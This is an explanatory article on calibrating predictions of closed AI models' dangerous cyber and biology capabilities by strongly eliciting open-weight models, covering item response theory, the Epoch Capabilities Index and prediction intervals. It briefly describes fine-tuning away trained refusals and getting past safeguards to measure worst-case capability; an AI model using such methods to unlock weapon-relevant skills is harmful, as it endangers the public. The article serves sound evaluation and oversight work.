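# Using open-weight AI models to calibrate predictions of dangerous capabilities

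## Why outside evaluators would calibrate on open-weight models

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI model has skills that could help someone do severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or working with a dangerous virus. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, and government institutes and nonprofits run others. The scores inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Most of the strongest models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through interfaces that the developer controls. Other models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), modify them and run the model.

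The proposal is for evaluators to use that freedom to measure many open-weight models at their strongest and work out how dangerous-capability scores rise with general ability. They could then predict a closed model's score from its known general ability. Whether anyone should trust that prediction is a harder question, and partly an empirical one.

### What a test score depends on

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno's primer for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the purpose of these tests as finding out what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. In practice, the tests are scored sets of tasks.

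A cyber example is Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, which tests a model on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It records how far the model gets with each flaw, from reproducing a crash to running code of its choice on the target. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used the test in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32% and never got as far as running code of its choice.

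For biology, a common choice is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about virology lab experiments that go wrong. The questions depend on practical know-how that is hard to look up. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the test's developers as saying that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. The nonprofit SecureBio, which built the test, gave it to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the model scored 52.0%.

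Capability scores depend on the tester as well as the model. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, more computing power or further training. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes two weeks of work to improve one leading model's scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its steps. This raised the score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without any change to the model itself. Elsewhere, AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

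Refusals can distort a score far more than a poor scaffold does. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's own open-weight model gpt-oss on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The release version scored 0.0 because it declined to answer. After the team trained the model to stop refusing and trained it further on biology, it passed the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. SecureBio had a milder version of this problem with Anthropic's Opus 4, which refused over 90% of a test on dangerous pathogens and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the few questions it did answer. Those may have been the easy questions, but a tester has no good way of knowing.

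### What an outsider can learn from a low score

Developers know their own models best and have the most freedom to elicit their capabilities, but they also have a stake in the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest in which the same company pursues capability, speed and market position while deciding whether its own system is too risky to release, and safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. Even a team acting in good faith will publish a low score if it runs out of time to build a good scaffold. Because public documents rarely give the precise conditions of an evaluation, readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test.

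Outsiders can run the test themselves, but through a public interface they test the model's safeguards as well as its capabilities. Model-level safeguards are part of the model, mainly refusals that developers train into it. System-level safeguards, such as classifiers that block requests or answers, operate outside the model.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 tasks built on vulnerable software, asking them in turn to analyse a flaw, demonstrate it and exploit it. Five of the seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a flaw, and so scored zero on those requests. The three open-weight models rarely refused and succeeded on 59 to 64% of them. These scores are poor evidence that the open-weight models are much more capable attackers, because 99.5% of the closed models' refusals came from the provider's filters or an automatic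 switch to another model, rather than from the model itself. In twelve cases, a closed model had already left a working demonstration or exploit in its workspace when the refusal came.

Providers sometimes filter silently. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, names this as its main limitation. The share of empty responses ranged from zero to 78.6%, which makes it hard to separate what an interface returns from what the model behind it can do.

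Developers sometimes disable filters for outside evaluators. OpenAI switched off its biological content filter for the week SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, but the model itself still refused often on most of the tasks in a protein-design test. UK AISI and CAISI have also tested American closed models with system-level safeguards disabled. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation group METR got more non-public information and more editorial independence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI than earlier outside evaluations had. All of this access depends on the developers' consent, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. A government mandate does not guarantee full access either. AISI warns that it may underestimate the ceiling of capabilities, in part because it often cannot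 fine-tune the models it tests (train them further on a chosen set of examples).

An expected score that owed nothing to the developer's own testing would give outsiders something to hold a reported score against.

### The proposal

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose open-weight models that span a wide range of general capability, from weak ones to the best available. These form the calibration set. A general-capability index supplies the measure of each model's ability by condensing its results on many ordinary benchmarks into one number.
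2. Elicit each model as strongly as possible on the dangerous-capability test. Strong elicitation includes refusal removal and fine-tuning for the tested domain, on top of good tools and a generous computing budget.
3. Fit the relation between the index and the dangerous-capability scores, using a regression that also shows how widely individual models scatter around it.
4. Insert the closed model's general-capability index. Outsiders can measure this through the public interface, since ordinary benchmarks in mathematics or coding seldom trigger refusals. Out comes a predicted score with a margin of error.
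5. Compare the prediction with the score that the developer reported.

The best-known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, the ECI covers coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. It uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across test settings, and fixes its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

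Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outside evaluator uses fifteen open-weight models with ECI values between 120 and 150 to fit a line relating ECI to scores on an exploit test. For a closed model with an ECI of 152, the line predicts a score of 60%, give or take 10 points, but the developer has reported 25%. The developer may have tested the model poorly or tested a version that refuses. It may also have removed hazardous material from the training data, in which case the model really is weaker on this test than its general ability suggests. Or the relation may not hold for closed models. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, but it gives the evaluator a specific question to ask the developer, which the reported score alone would not.

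The last step requires both sides to be able to run the same test. ExploitBench is public, but some of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues used are internal to OpenAI, and an outsider cannot draw a line for a test without access to its questions.

Some of the data and methods needed for this calibration already exist. In July 2026, CAISI assessed the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and placed it level with GPT-5.2 on a general scale and with Opus 4.6 on a cyber scale, which gives one point on the graph. SecureBio publishes a Bio Capabilities Index that uses the same method as the ECI, and it tests every model in the same configuration. This makes comparisons fair but doesn't necessarily elicit each model's best performance.

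Evaluators rarely apply strong elicitation to a whole calibration set. Wallace and colleagues modelled an attacker with a seven-figure dollar compute budget and used OpenAI's own training methods, but only on gpt-oss. They left the rival open-weight models unmodified, and say that they therefore underestimate those models' worst-case capabilities. The UK's AISI did no special elicitation for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), and likewise thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models' maximum capabilities.

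If evaluators under-elicit the open-weight models they calibrate on, the fitted line will predict capabilities that are too low. A developer's equally weak test of a closed model would then match the prediction, and evaluators using this method would miss the under-elicitation it is meant to detect.

### What downloadable weights allow

Fine-tuning is the largest advantage of open weights. An evaluator can train the model on exploit-writing or virology, as a determined attacker would, and measure how much its performance improves. Some developers of closed models allow fine-tuning through an interface, but they set the terms.

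Evaluators who have a model's weights can also train away its refusals. Wallace and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until its refusal rate was near zero, without damaging its performance on ordinary benchmarks. AISI describes trained refusals as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights, whereas monitoring, classifiers and user bans work only while a developer controls access. Without the weights, an outsider has to find jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) or ask the developer for a helpful-only version, one trained to comply with every request.

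Repeating a test on an open-weight model takes only computing time. This is useful because many dangerous tasks require only one success. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An outsider who sent a closed model hundreds of requests for exploits would risk losing their account.

Providers also cannot change or withdraw open-weight models, which AISI counts among the models' benefits. A second team can therefore retest the same model years later and check the first team's result. Closed systems change often, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

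Only evaluators who run the model themselves get all four advantages. Many rent it from a hosting company, which brings back some of the problems of closed models. Saebo and colleagues used the open-weight MiMo V2.6 Pro through a host, and the host's content filter produced all ten of the refusals they recorded for the model.

### Where closed frontier models differ

A relation fitted to open-weight models transfers if it also holds for models outside the calibration set, in this case closed frontier models. These models differ from the calibration set in their training, safeguards and higher capability, and the value of the proposal depends on how much those differences change the relation.

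Training is the factor outsiders know least about. Two models can have the same score on a general-capability index, one through broad ability and the other through heavy training on the kinds of benchmarks the index includes. AISI has suggested that developers behind the frontier may optimise more for mainstream benchmarks. If so, the index overstates the general ability of many open-weight models, and a line fitted to their scores would predict too low a dangerous-capability score for a closed model with the same index score. If the closed model's developer filtered hazardous biology out of its training data, that would push the error in the opposite direction.

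Safeguards differ greatly between models. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious model refused almost all of the dangerous biology prompts, while even the best-scoring open-weight model refused less than half. Strong elicitation removes whatever safeguards the open-weight models have, so a line fitted to their scores predicts what a closed model could do without safeguards. A developer's published score may instead measure what the closed model does with its safeguards running. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, but allows a closed model to be judged as deployed, safeguards included. Both rules are sensible for deciding on a release, but scores gathered under one are not comparable with scores gathered under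 the other. A fair comparison needs something like the helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 that Wallace and colleagues compared with gpt-oss in biology.

The best closed models are some months ahead of the best open-weight ones, so evaluators have to extrapolate a trend fitted to open-weight models beyond its data, where it may not stay linear. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. CSIS adds that models do not become dangerous evenly across domains as they become more intelligent, which is a reason to fit cyber and biology separately and to expect surprises in either.

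*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests a related method, in which AI judges compare pairs of transcripts from benchmarks that models have largely mastered to predict capability. The predictions carried over to six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though outsiders usually cannot see how such models reason. This is encouraging, but the closed-model test covered only coding, where developers have little reason to train refusals or filter data. Also, when reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) first appeared in early 2025, judges that predated them underestimated their capabilities.

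## The statistical fit and the conditions for transfer

Both the general-capability index and the line that evaluators would fit to it come from item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. Exam boards use it to compare students who took different exams. AI evaluators have a similar problem, because few AI models have results on exactly the same benchmarks.

### Ability, difficulty and odds

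The simplest item response model gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applies it to AI models and benchmark tasks. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance.

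The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and a 91% chance is odds of about 10. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is exactly θ − δ, so an extra unit of ability adds 1 to the log-odds on every task. CAISI publishes its results on a rescaled version of this scale, with the same spacing as chess ratings, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by 10. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time, and a model 400 points weaker about 9%. A 100-point lead multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

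The fit estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together by searching for the values that best reproduce the whole table of successes and failures. Tasks that only the strongest models solve get high difficulties, so a model that happened to take mostly hard tasks isn't penalised for a low raw score. CAISI fitted its overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks. It also used the method to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro would score 32% on a full set of hacking challenges, based on only some of the tasks. The cyber scale has a separate fit, so a model's position on one scale can't be used to work out its position on the other.

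This is a one-parameter model because tasks differ only in difficulty. It assumes that every task distinguishes strong AI models from weak ones equally well, and it has no term for lucky guesses. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts well. In *Messier* (2026), a corpus of results from AI agents, a one-parameter fit ranked 74 models much as the ECI does, with a rank correlation of 0.84. This gives some support for the order of the models, but a regression also uses the distances between them, which a rank correlation does not measure.

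### How the ECI is built

Results on individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks, so the ECI starts from average scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope is there because a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, scores shoot up over a narrow range of capability, and if they vary a lot, scores climb slowly. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, about 145. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

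*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairs. It fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimising the squared gaps between expected and actual scores. The fit does not determine the scale, because adding ten points to every capability and difficulty changes no expected score, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch sets the scale by holding Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at their fixed values.

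In November 2026 Epoch replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which returns a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best value. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the change. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to receive an ECI. The new method can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch moves them to 0.1% and 99.9%. The results depend on that choice, according to *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026). This is awkward for calibration because perfect scores are most common among the strongest models, which evaluators most want to place correctly.

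No single number describes a model fully, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, but their index, the ECI, fits benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between expected and actual scores was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor behind benchmark scores appears to be a proxy for model size. If the same is true of the ECI, a relation between the index and virology scores might instead be a relation between model size and virology scores. A closed model that reached a given ECI score through better training rather than greater size would then not fit that relation.

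The general ECI suits cyber tests because almost none of its benchmarks concern cybersecurity, so evaluators who use it are not predicting exploit scores from other exploit scores. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate Cyber ECI with 34 additional cyber benchmarks, but using it as the predictor could bring a developer's own cyber results into a prediction meant to exclude them. Some models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a Cyber ECI but no general ECI, so evaluators can't make a prediction for them.

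### A worked example

With an index in hand, the regression is a straight line:

L = a + b × C + error

The regression fits the line L = a + bC, where L is the log-odds of success on the dangerous-capability test and C is the general-capability index. Log-odds are better than percentages because a straight line fitted to percentages would eventually predict values below 0 or above 100. The regression treats the dangerous-capability test as one more benchmark on the ECI's scale, with slope b and difficulty −a/b.

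The following numbers are invented. An evaluator elicits six open-weight models on an exploit test and gets these results.

| Open-weight model | Index | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 141 | −3.0 | 5% |
| B | 144 | −2.5 | 8% |
| C | 146 | −2.3 | 9% |
| D | 148 | −1.7 | 15% |
| E | 150 | −1.5 | 18% |
| F | 152 | −1.1 | 25% |

Least squares gives a slope of about 0.174, so the odds of success roughly double with every four points on the index. The six models average 146.8 on the index and −2.02 in log-odds. For a closed model with an index of 158, which is 11.2 points above that average, the predicted log-odds are −2.02 + 0.174 × 11.2 = −0.07, or a score of 48%.

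The 95% prediction interval around it is

predicted L ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (C₀ − C̄)² / Σ(Cᵢ − C̄)²)

Here n is the number of open-weight models, C₀ is the closed model's index, and C̄ is the average index of the open-weight models. The typical distance of the models from the line, s, is 0.093. The multiplier t, which is 2.78 for six models, accounts for the small number of models. Under the root, the 1 represents the scatter of a new model around the line, 1/n the uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term the uncertainty about its slope. This term grows with the square of the distance between C₀ and C̄, so extrapolating further makes the prediction less certain.

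| Index | Predicted score | 95% interval | Half-width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | 12% | 9% to 15% | 0.28 |
| 152 | 25% | 19% to 31% | 0.32 |
| 158 | 48% | 38% to 59% | 0.43 |
| 165 | 76% | 64% to 85% | 0.59 |

An extrapolation of six points is not unusual. Epoch AI put the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models at eight points from January to late May 2026.

Without the 1 under the square root, the formula gives only the uncertainty in the trend line's position, which is what the shaded bands around CAISI's trend lines show. An evaluator judging a single closed model needs the wider interval that includes the 1, because individual models would scatter around the line even if its position were known exactly.

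Real intervals would probably be much wider than these, because the invented scores lie unrealistically close to their line. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, a 5% score has a standard error of up to 0.46 log-odds from chance alone, about five times the scatter in the example. If s were 0.3, the interval at 158 would run from 19% to 79%. Repeated attempts reduce the error from chance, and they are cheap to run on open-weight models.

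The fit also places the test's difficulty at about 158.4, well above the capability of the strongest open-weight model. Ho and colleagues had few models that did well on the newest benchmarks in their data, and they think their method somewhat overestimated the difficulty of those benchmarks because most scores sat on the flat lower part of the S-curve. A similar overestimate here would make the prediction for a closed model too low.

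The interval is also valid only if the new model is of the same kind as the old ones. Epoch AI fitted a trend over time to leading models that did not use step-by-step reasoning, with a 90% prediction interval for the next one. For mid-December 2024, the interval's upper bound was about 139. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released that week, scored 142.7. The interval was calculated correctly, but o1 did not belong to the population used to fit the trend. An interval fitted to open-weight models could fail for closed frontier models for the same reason, if they belong to a different population.

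### What transfer requires

To put that question formally, add closed models to the regression. Let G be 1 for a closed model and 0 for an open-weight one:

L = a + b × C + c × G + d × G × (C − 150) + error

The group term, c, is the gap between closed and open-weight models with an index of 150. The group slope, d, is how much that gap changes with each additional index point. If d is zero, the gap is the same at every index value, and c is the offset. The relation transfers if c and d are both zero and evaluators have elicited both groups equally well, meaning that both groups' scores fall equally far short of what the models can do. Identical tools and budgets don't guarantee this, since the same scaffold may suit one model better than another.

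An offset of 0.5 would raise the closed model in the example from 48% to 61%. A group slope of 0.05 with no gap at 150 would raise it to 58%, and the error would grow as models get stronger.

Psychometricians use the same regression to check selection tests. If a college entrance exam predicts grades well for one group of students but consistently underpredicts them for another, it shows differential prediction, which the group term and group slope measure. Differential item functioning is the equivalent for single questions, where two people of equal ability have different chances of answering correctly because they belong to different groups. For instance, a question about sailing vocabulary may favour children from the coast.

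A failure of transfer is a case of differential prediction, with open-weight and closed models as the two groups. Differential item functioning can affect the index as well as the dangerous-capability test, and Ho and colleagues found signs of it when comparing models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability implied, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, an image-based benchmark. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found that much of the variation left after accounting for overall capability lay along a dimension he called "Claudiness", which combines strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics.

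A single group term for closed models is crude because it averages over developers, such as Anthropic and Google, whose models may deviate in opposite directions. An average offset of zero could be the result of two large offsets that cancel out.

Estimating c and d requires closed-model scores from strongly elicited tests, which are scarce. Distinguishing an offset from a difference in slope takes at least two closed models at different points on the index. Preferably, some should overlap with the open-weight models on the index, so that extrapolation error isn't mistaken for either. Small offsets are also easy to miss. In the example, a single closed model at 158 would have to differ from the prediction by more than 0.43 log-odds before an evaluator could call it a departure. Failing to find an offset with so few models is weak evidence that there isn't one.

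### Why under-elicitation looks like an offset

Suppose the evaluator's poor tools caused all six open-weight models to score 0.5 log-odds below what they could do. The fit would look normal because the slope would still be 0.174 and the scatter would be unchanged. But the whole line would be lower, and the prediction for the closed model would drop from 48% to 36%, with an interval from 27% to 46%.

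Now suppose that someone elicits the closed model properly and it scores 48%. It lands above the interval, and the evaluator concludes that closed models have an offset of 0.5. In fact there is none. But if the open-weight models really were that much worse at writing exploits than closed models with the same index, and everyone had tested them perfectly, the numbers would be identical. When the group slope is zero and noise is left aside,

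measured gap = true offset + open-weight shortfall − closed shortfall

where a shortfall is the distance between a model's measured log-odds and its full ability. The scores reveal only the sum. Separating the terms takes an experiment, such as fine-tuning one of the open-weight models further to see how much its score rises.

The inflated index values that AISI suspected also lower the prediction. Epoch AI notes evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. If tuning for public benchmarks added three points to every open-weight model's index in the example, the prediction would fall by 0.52 log-odds, slightly more than it did with the poor tools.

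Weak elicitation on the ordinary benchmarks has the opposite effect. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt from GLM-5.2's developer, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. If an evaluator missed such a prompt, an open-weight model's index would be too low, and its exploit score would look high for its ability. Elicitation therefore has to be good on both the ordinary benchmarks and the exploit tests.

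### Related models and an uncertain index

The interval formula counts each model as independent evidence, but the leading open-weight models come in families. Z.ai's GLM series and Moonshot's Kimi series each have several entries in Epoch's table. Successive models from one developer are likely to share training data and methods, so if one is unusually good at exploits for its index, the next probably will be too.

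If the six models in the example came from three developers, two from each, a cautious evaluator might average each pair and fit the line to three points. The multiplier t would then rise from 2.78 to 12.7, and the interval would be nearly useless. This is the pessimistic extreme, since two related models provide more information than one. It is better to give each family its own deviation from the line and estimate how much families differ. A closed model from a developer outside the calibration set has a new family deviation, which the interval must account for. Adding developers is therefore more useful than adding versions of the same model. The evaluator can check the fit by leaving out one family at a time and seeing how well the remaining ones predict it.

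Error in the index is a subtler problem. The regression treats each index value as exact, but the intervals Epoch AI publishes are sometimes very wide. In its table of September 2026, Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-Max has an ECI of 143.8 with a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8. On the invented line, the ends of that interval correspond to exploit scores of 4% and 47%. Few models have intervals this wide, but even GPT-5.5's interval, from 156.4 to 161.5, corresponds to scores from 41% to 63% on the same line.

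These intervals predate the Bayesian fit. Epoch computed them by resampling the benchmark scores and refitting the index each time. They also depend on what counts as error. Epoch's analysis of data up to May 2026 had given GPT-5.5 an interval from 155.4 to 165.8, about twice as wide. In that analysis GPT-5 also had an interval, even though its value of 150 helps to define the scale. Calibration is sensitive mainly to errors in the distances between models. Errors that move all models up or down together do little harm to a prediction, because the calibration set moves with the target.

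Error in the closed model's own index makes the prediction less certain. In the example, a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about what GPT-5.5's September interval implies, would widen the prediction interval from 38–59% to roughly 32–64%.

Errors in the open-weight models' index values do something else: they flatten the slope. Random error spreads the models out horizontally without changing their exploit scores, so the line through them is less steep. On average,

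fitted slope = true slope × (variance of true index values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

The six index values in the example have a variance of 16.2. If errors in these values have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, they account for 2.25 of that variance, and the fitted slope is 86% of the true slope, which would be 0.202. Using the true slope would raise the prediction from 48% to 56%. Underestimating the slope makes predictions too low at the frontier but has little effect near the middle of the calibration set.

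Statisticians often leave this flattening uncorrected when they only want predictions. This is sound if the new case comes from the same population and is measured with the same amount of error, because an extreme measured value is then partly luck and the flatter line allows for it. A closed frontier model comes from a different and stronger population, so there is no reason to pull its prediction towards the average open-weight model. It still makes sense to pull it a little towards other closed models, because a model picked for topping the table has probably had some luck, which makes its index, and any prediction based on it, slightly too high.

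To account for error in the index, Epoch refitted its trend over time to each of 500 resampled versions of the index, added the scatter of models around each line, and computed an interval from the combined results. The interval was 8.0 points wide in June 2026, when the fitted data end, and 9.8 points wide by early December. Evaluators could use the same procedure here, resampling the exploit scores as well as the index. This would widen the interval to reflect error in the index, but evaluators would need to correct separately for the flattening of the slope.

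### Splitting a prediction error

Suppose the developer of the closed model at 158 reports a score of 30%. In log-odds that is −0.85, which is 0.78 below the prediction. The difference breaks down as

reported − predicted = training + elicitation + extrapolation + noise

The training part is the effect that c and d describe, in which the developer's training makes a closed model better or worse at this test than its index suggests. The elicitation part is the open-weight shortfall minus the closed-model shortfall. It also includes refusals if the developer tested a version that refuses. The extrapolation part is the error from a relation that bends between 152 and 158. The noise part covers chance variation in the scores, error in the index and the ordinary scatter among models.

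Noise is the easiest explanation to put bounds on. A score of 30% is below the 38–59% interval and just below the wider 32–64% interval, so noise alone is an unlikely but possible explanation.

Evaluators can partly check extrapolation by leaving their strongest open-weight models out of the fit and predicting their scores. In the example, a line fitted to the four weakest models predicts −1.09 for the model at 152, which scored −1.1, so the relation is straight up to that point. Checking it further requires waiting a few months for stronger open-weight models, which is practical for research but too late for a release decision.

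That leaves elicitation and training. Further analysis of the same scores won't distinguish between them, so these are the points to raise with the developer.

Under-elicited open-weight models, inflated index values and a flattened slope all make the prediction too low, so a reported score below the prediction needs an explanation all the more.

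## Tests of whether general capability predicts specific scores

Calibration assumes that a model's general capability predicts how well it does on a particular test. Researchers have checked similar assumptions by fitting a relation on some models and using it to predict the scores of others. Most of these checks concern ordinary skills, but they show how large the prediction errors get and on which tests they occur.

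### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law describes how performance improves with the computing power used in training. Fitting one normally means training a series of models of different sizes, which few outsiders can afford. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used about 100 existing public models. Because developers differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of compute, no single curve relates compute to performance across their models. The researchers hypothesize that models from different developers follow a shared curve when performance is plotted against general ability, which is close to what calibration assumes.

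The team collected scores on eight ordinary benchmarks for 77 open base models (models that have not yet had training in following instructions) from 21 families. They then applied principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the differences between models. One component, roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variance. Adding a component for reasoning and another for programming brought the total to about 97%. The relation they fitted has the form

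L = a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃

where L is the log-odds of success on the target task and the S values are a model's positions on the three components. With only one component, this is the regression line that evaluators would use, with a different index.

The researchers tested the relation by fitting it to the 47 models that took no more compute to train than Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, and predicting the scores of the other 30. They chose four tasks that earlier research had called emergent, meaning that small models do little better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeed. These included unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. The fit predicted the rise accurately, even from models that performed poorly, and was much more accurate than a fit on training compute. They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and compared them with 20 newer models that September.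 The predictions held for models as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

Ruan and colleagues used both open and closed models, all trained to follow instructions, in their tests on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that require a model to act over many steps. They left the top-scoring tenth on each benchmark out of the fit, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions for these models were accurate, although every model in the fit scored more than 10% lower.

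This result is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about transfer. It involves only two closed models, and the split was by score, so the fit may have included weaker closed models. Neither benchmark tests tasks that developers would train a model to refuse.

The agent scores also depended heavily on the programming benchmark. A single general-capability index discards some of that information, so a coding score might be a useful second predictor for exploit tests. However, adding it would mean estimating a second slope, and a small calibration set barely has enough data to estimate one.

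Ruan and colleagues also looked at how few models would be enough. They searched for the combination of whole model families with the smallest expected prediction error, and found that 12 well-chosen models reproduced the main trends from all 47. Random selections did much worse, so the choice of models matters more than having many of them. Strong elicitation of a dozen models would take a lot of work but is feasible.

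For more recent agents, general capability correlates more loosely with METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain on the ECI corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched.

### Where extrapolation broke down

Kearns tried the same method on a much larger set of 4,395 models, all open, using 19 groups of reasoning puzzles from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. The thesis treats the dominant component as a proxy for model size, but size explains only part of what the puzzle scores have in common. After Kearns subtracted the effect of size, the average correlation between puzzle groups fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so among models of the same size, those that do better on one group still tend to do better on the others.

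Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets model size influence several separate capabilities and gives every benchmark its own error term. Principal component analysis has no such term, so quirks of a benchmark's format or wording end up in the capability estimates. To compare the methods, Kearns set aside one puzzle group at a time and estimated capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fit a regression to the 80% of models that scored lowest on the missing group and used it to predict the scores of the top 20%.

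| Predictor | Mean squared error, models in the fit | Mean squared error, top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

The structured model and principal components both predict scores far better than size alone. The structured model's advantage over principal components is not statistically significant (p = 0.637 for the top 20%), so these results are a weak reason to switch methods.

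For calibration, the differences between groups matter more than the averages. Extrapolation with principal components worked well in 12 of the 19 groups, where the error for the top models was smaller than the error within the fit. But two groups, "temporal sequences" and "web of lies", account for more than half of the total error. On "web of lies", a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth, the error within the fit was 0.528, which is better than average, but the error for the top models was 5.500.

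An evaluator who saw only the weaker models would have had no warning. A tight fit among open-weight models is therefore not good evidence that the trend continues in stronger models, and nobody can tell in advance whether an exploit test will behave like most of Kearns's puzzles or like "web of lies".

The test is somewhat harsher than a real prediction would be, because Kearns chose the top models by their scores on the task to be predicted. Some models reach the top partly through luck, which a regression cannot predict. Ruan and colleagues chose models the same way in their agent test. An evaluator who picks a closed model because it is new, or because its developer has just reported a score, avoids most of this problem.

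### How far closed models stray from their general level

Even if the line relating general capability to specific scores were exactly right, individual models would fall above or below it. Epoch AI's domain-specific scores give an idea of how far. A model with a maths score of 170 does as well on maths benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 170.

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a general ECI of 166 in September 2026. It scored 170 on maths and 164 on software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general score than GPT-6 Astra, at 164, but a higher software engineering score, at 167.

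Some of these deviations recur across a developer's models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude models were better at software engineering than their general level would predict. Their weakness in maths may be fading, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general level. A developer's past deviations therefore help predict its next model's scores, but the pattern can change.

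On the invented line from the worked example, each index point adds 0.174 to the log-odds, so a deviation of three points changes the log-odds by 0.52. If closed models typically deviated that much in either direction on an exploit test, the 95% interval around the 48% prediction would be about 25% to 72%, compared with 38% to 59% in the original example. The interval would be that wide even if the evaluator knew the line exactly, so testing more open-weight models would not narrow it.

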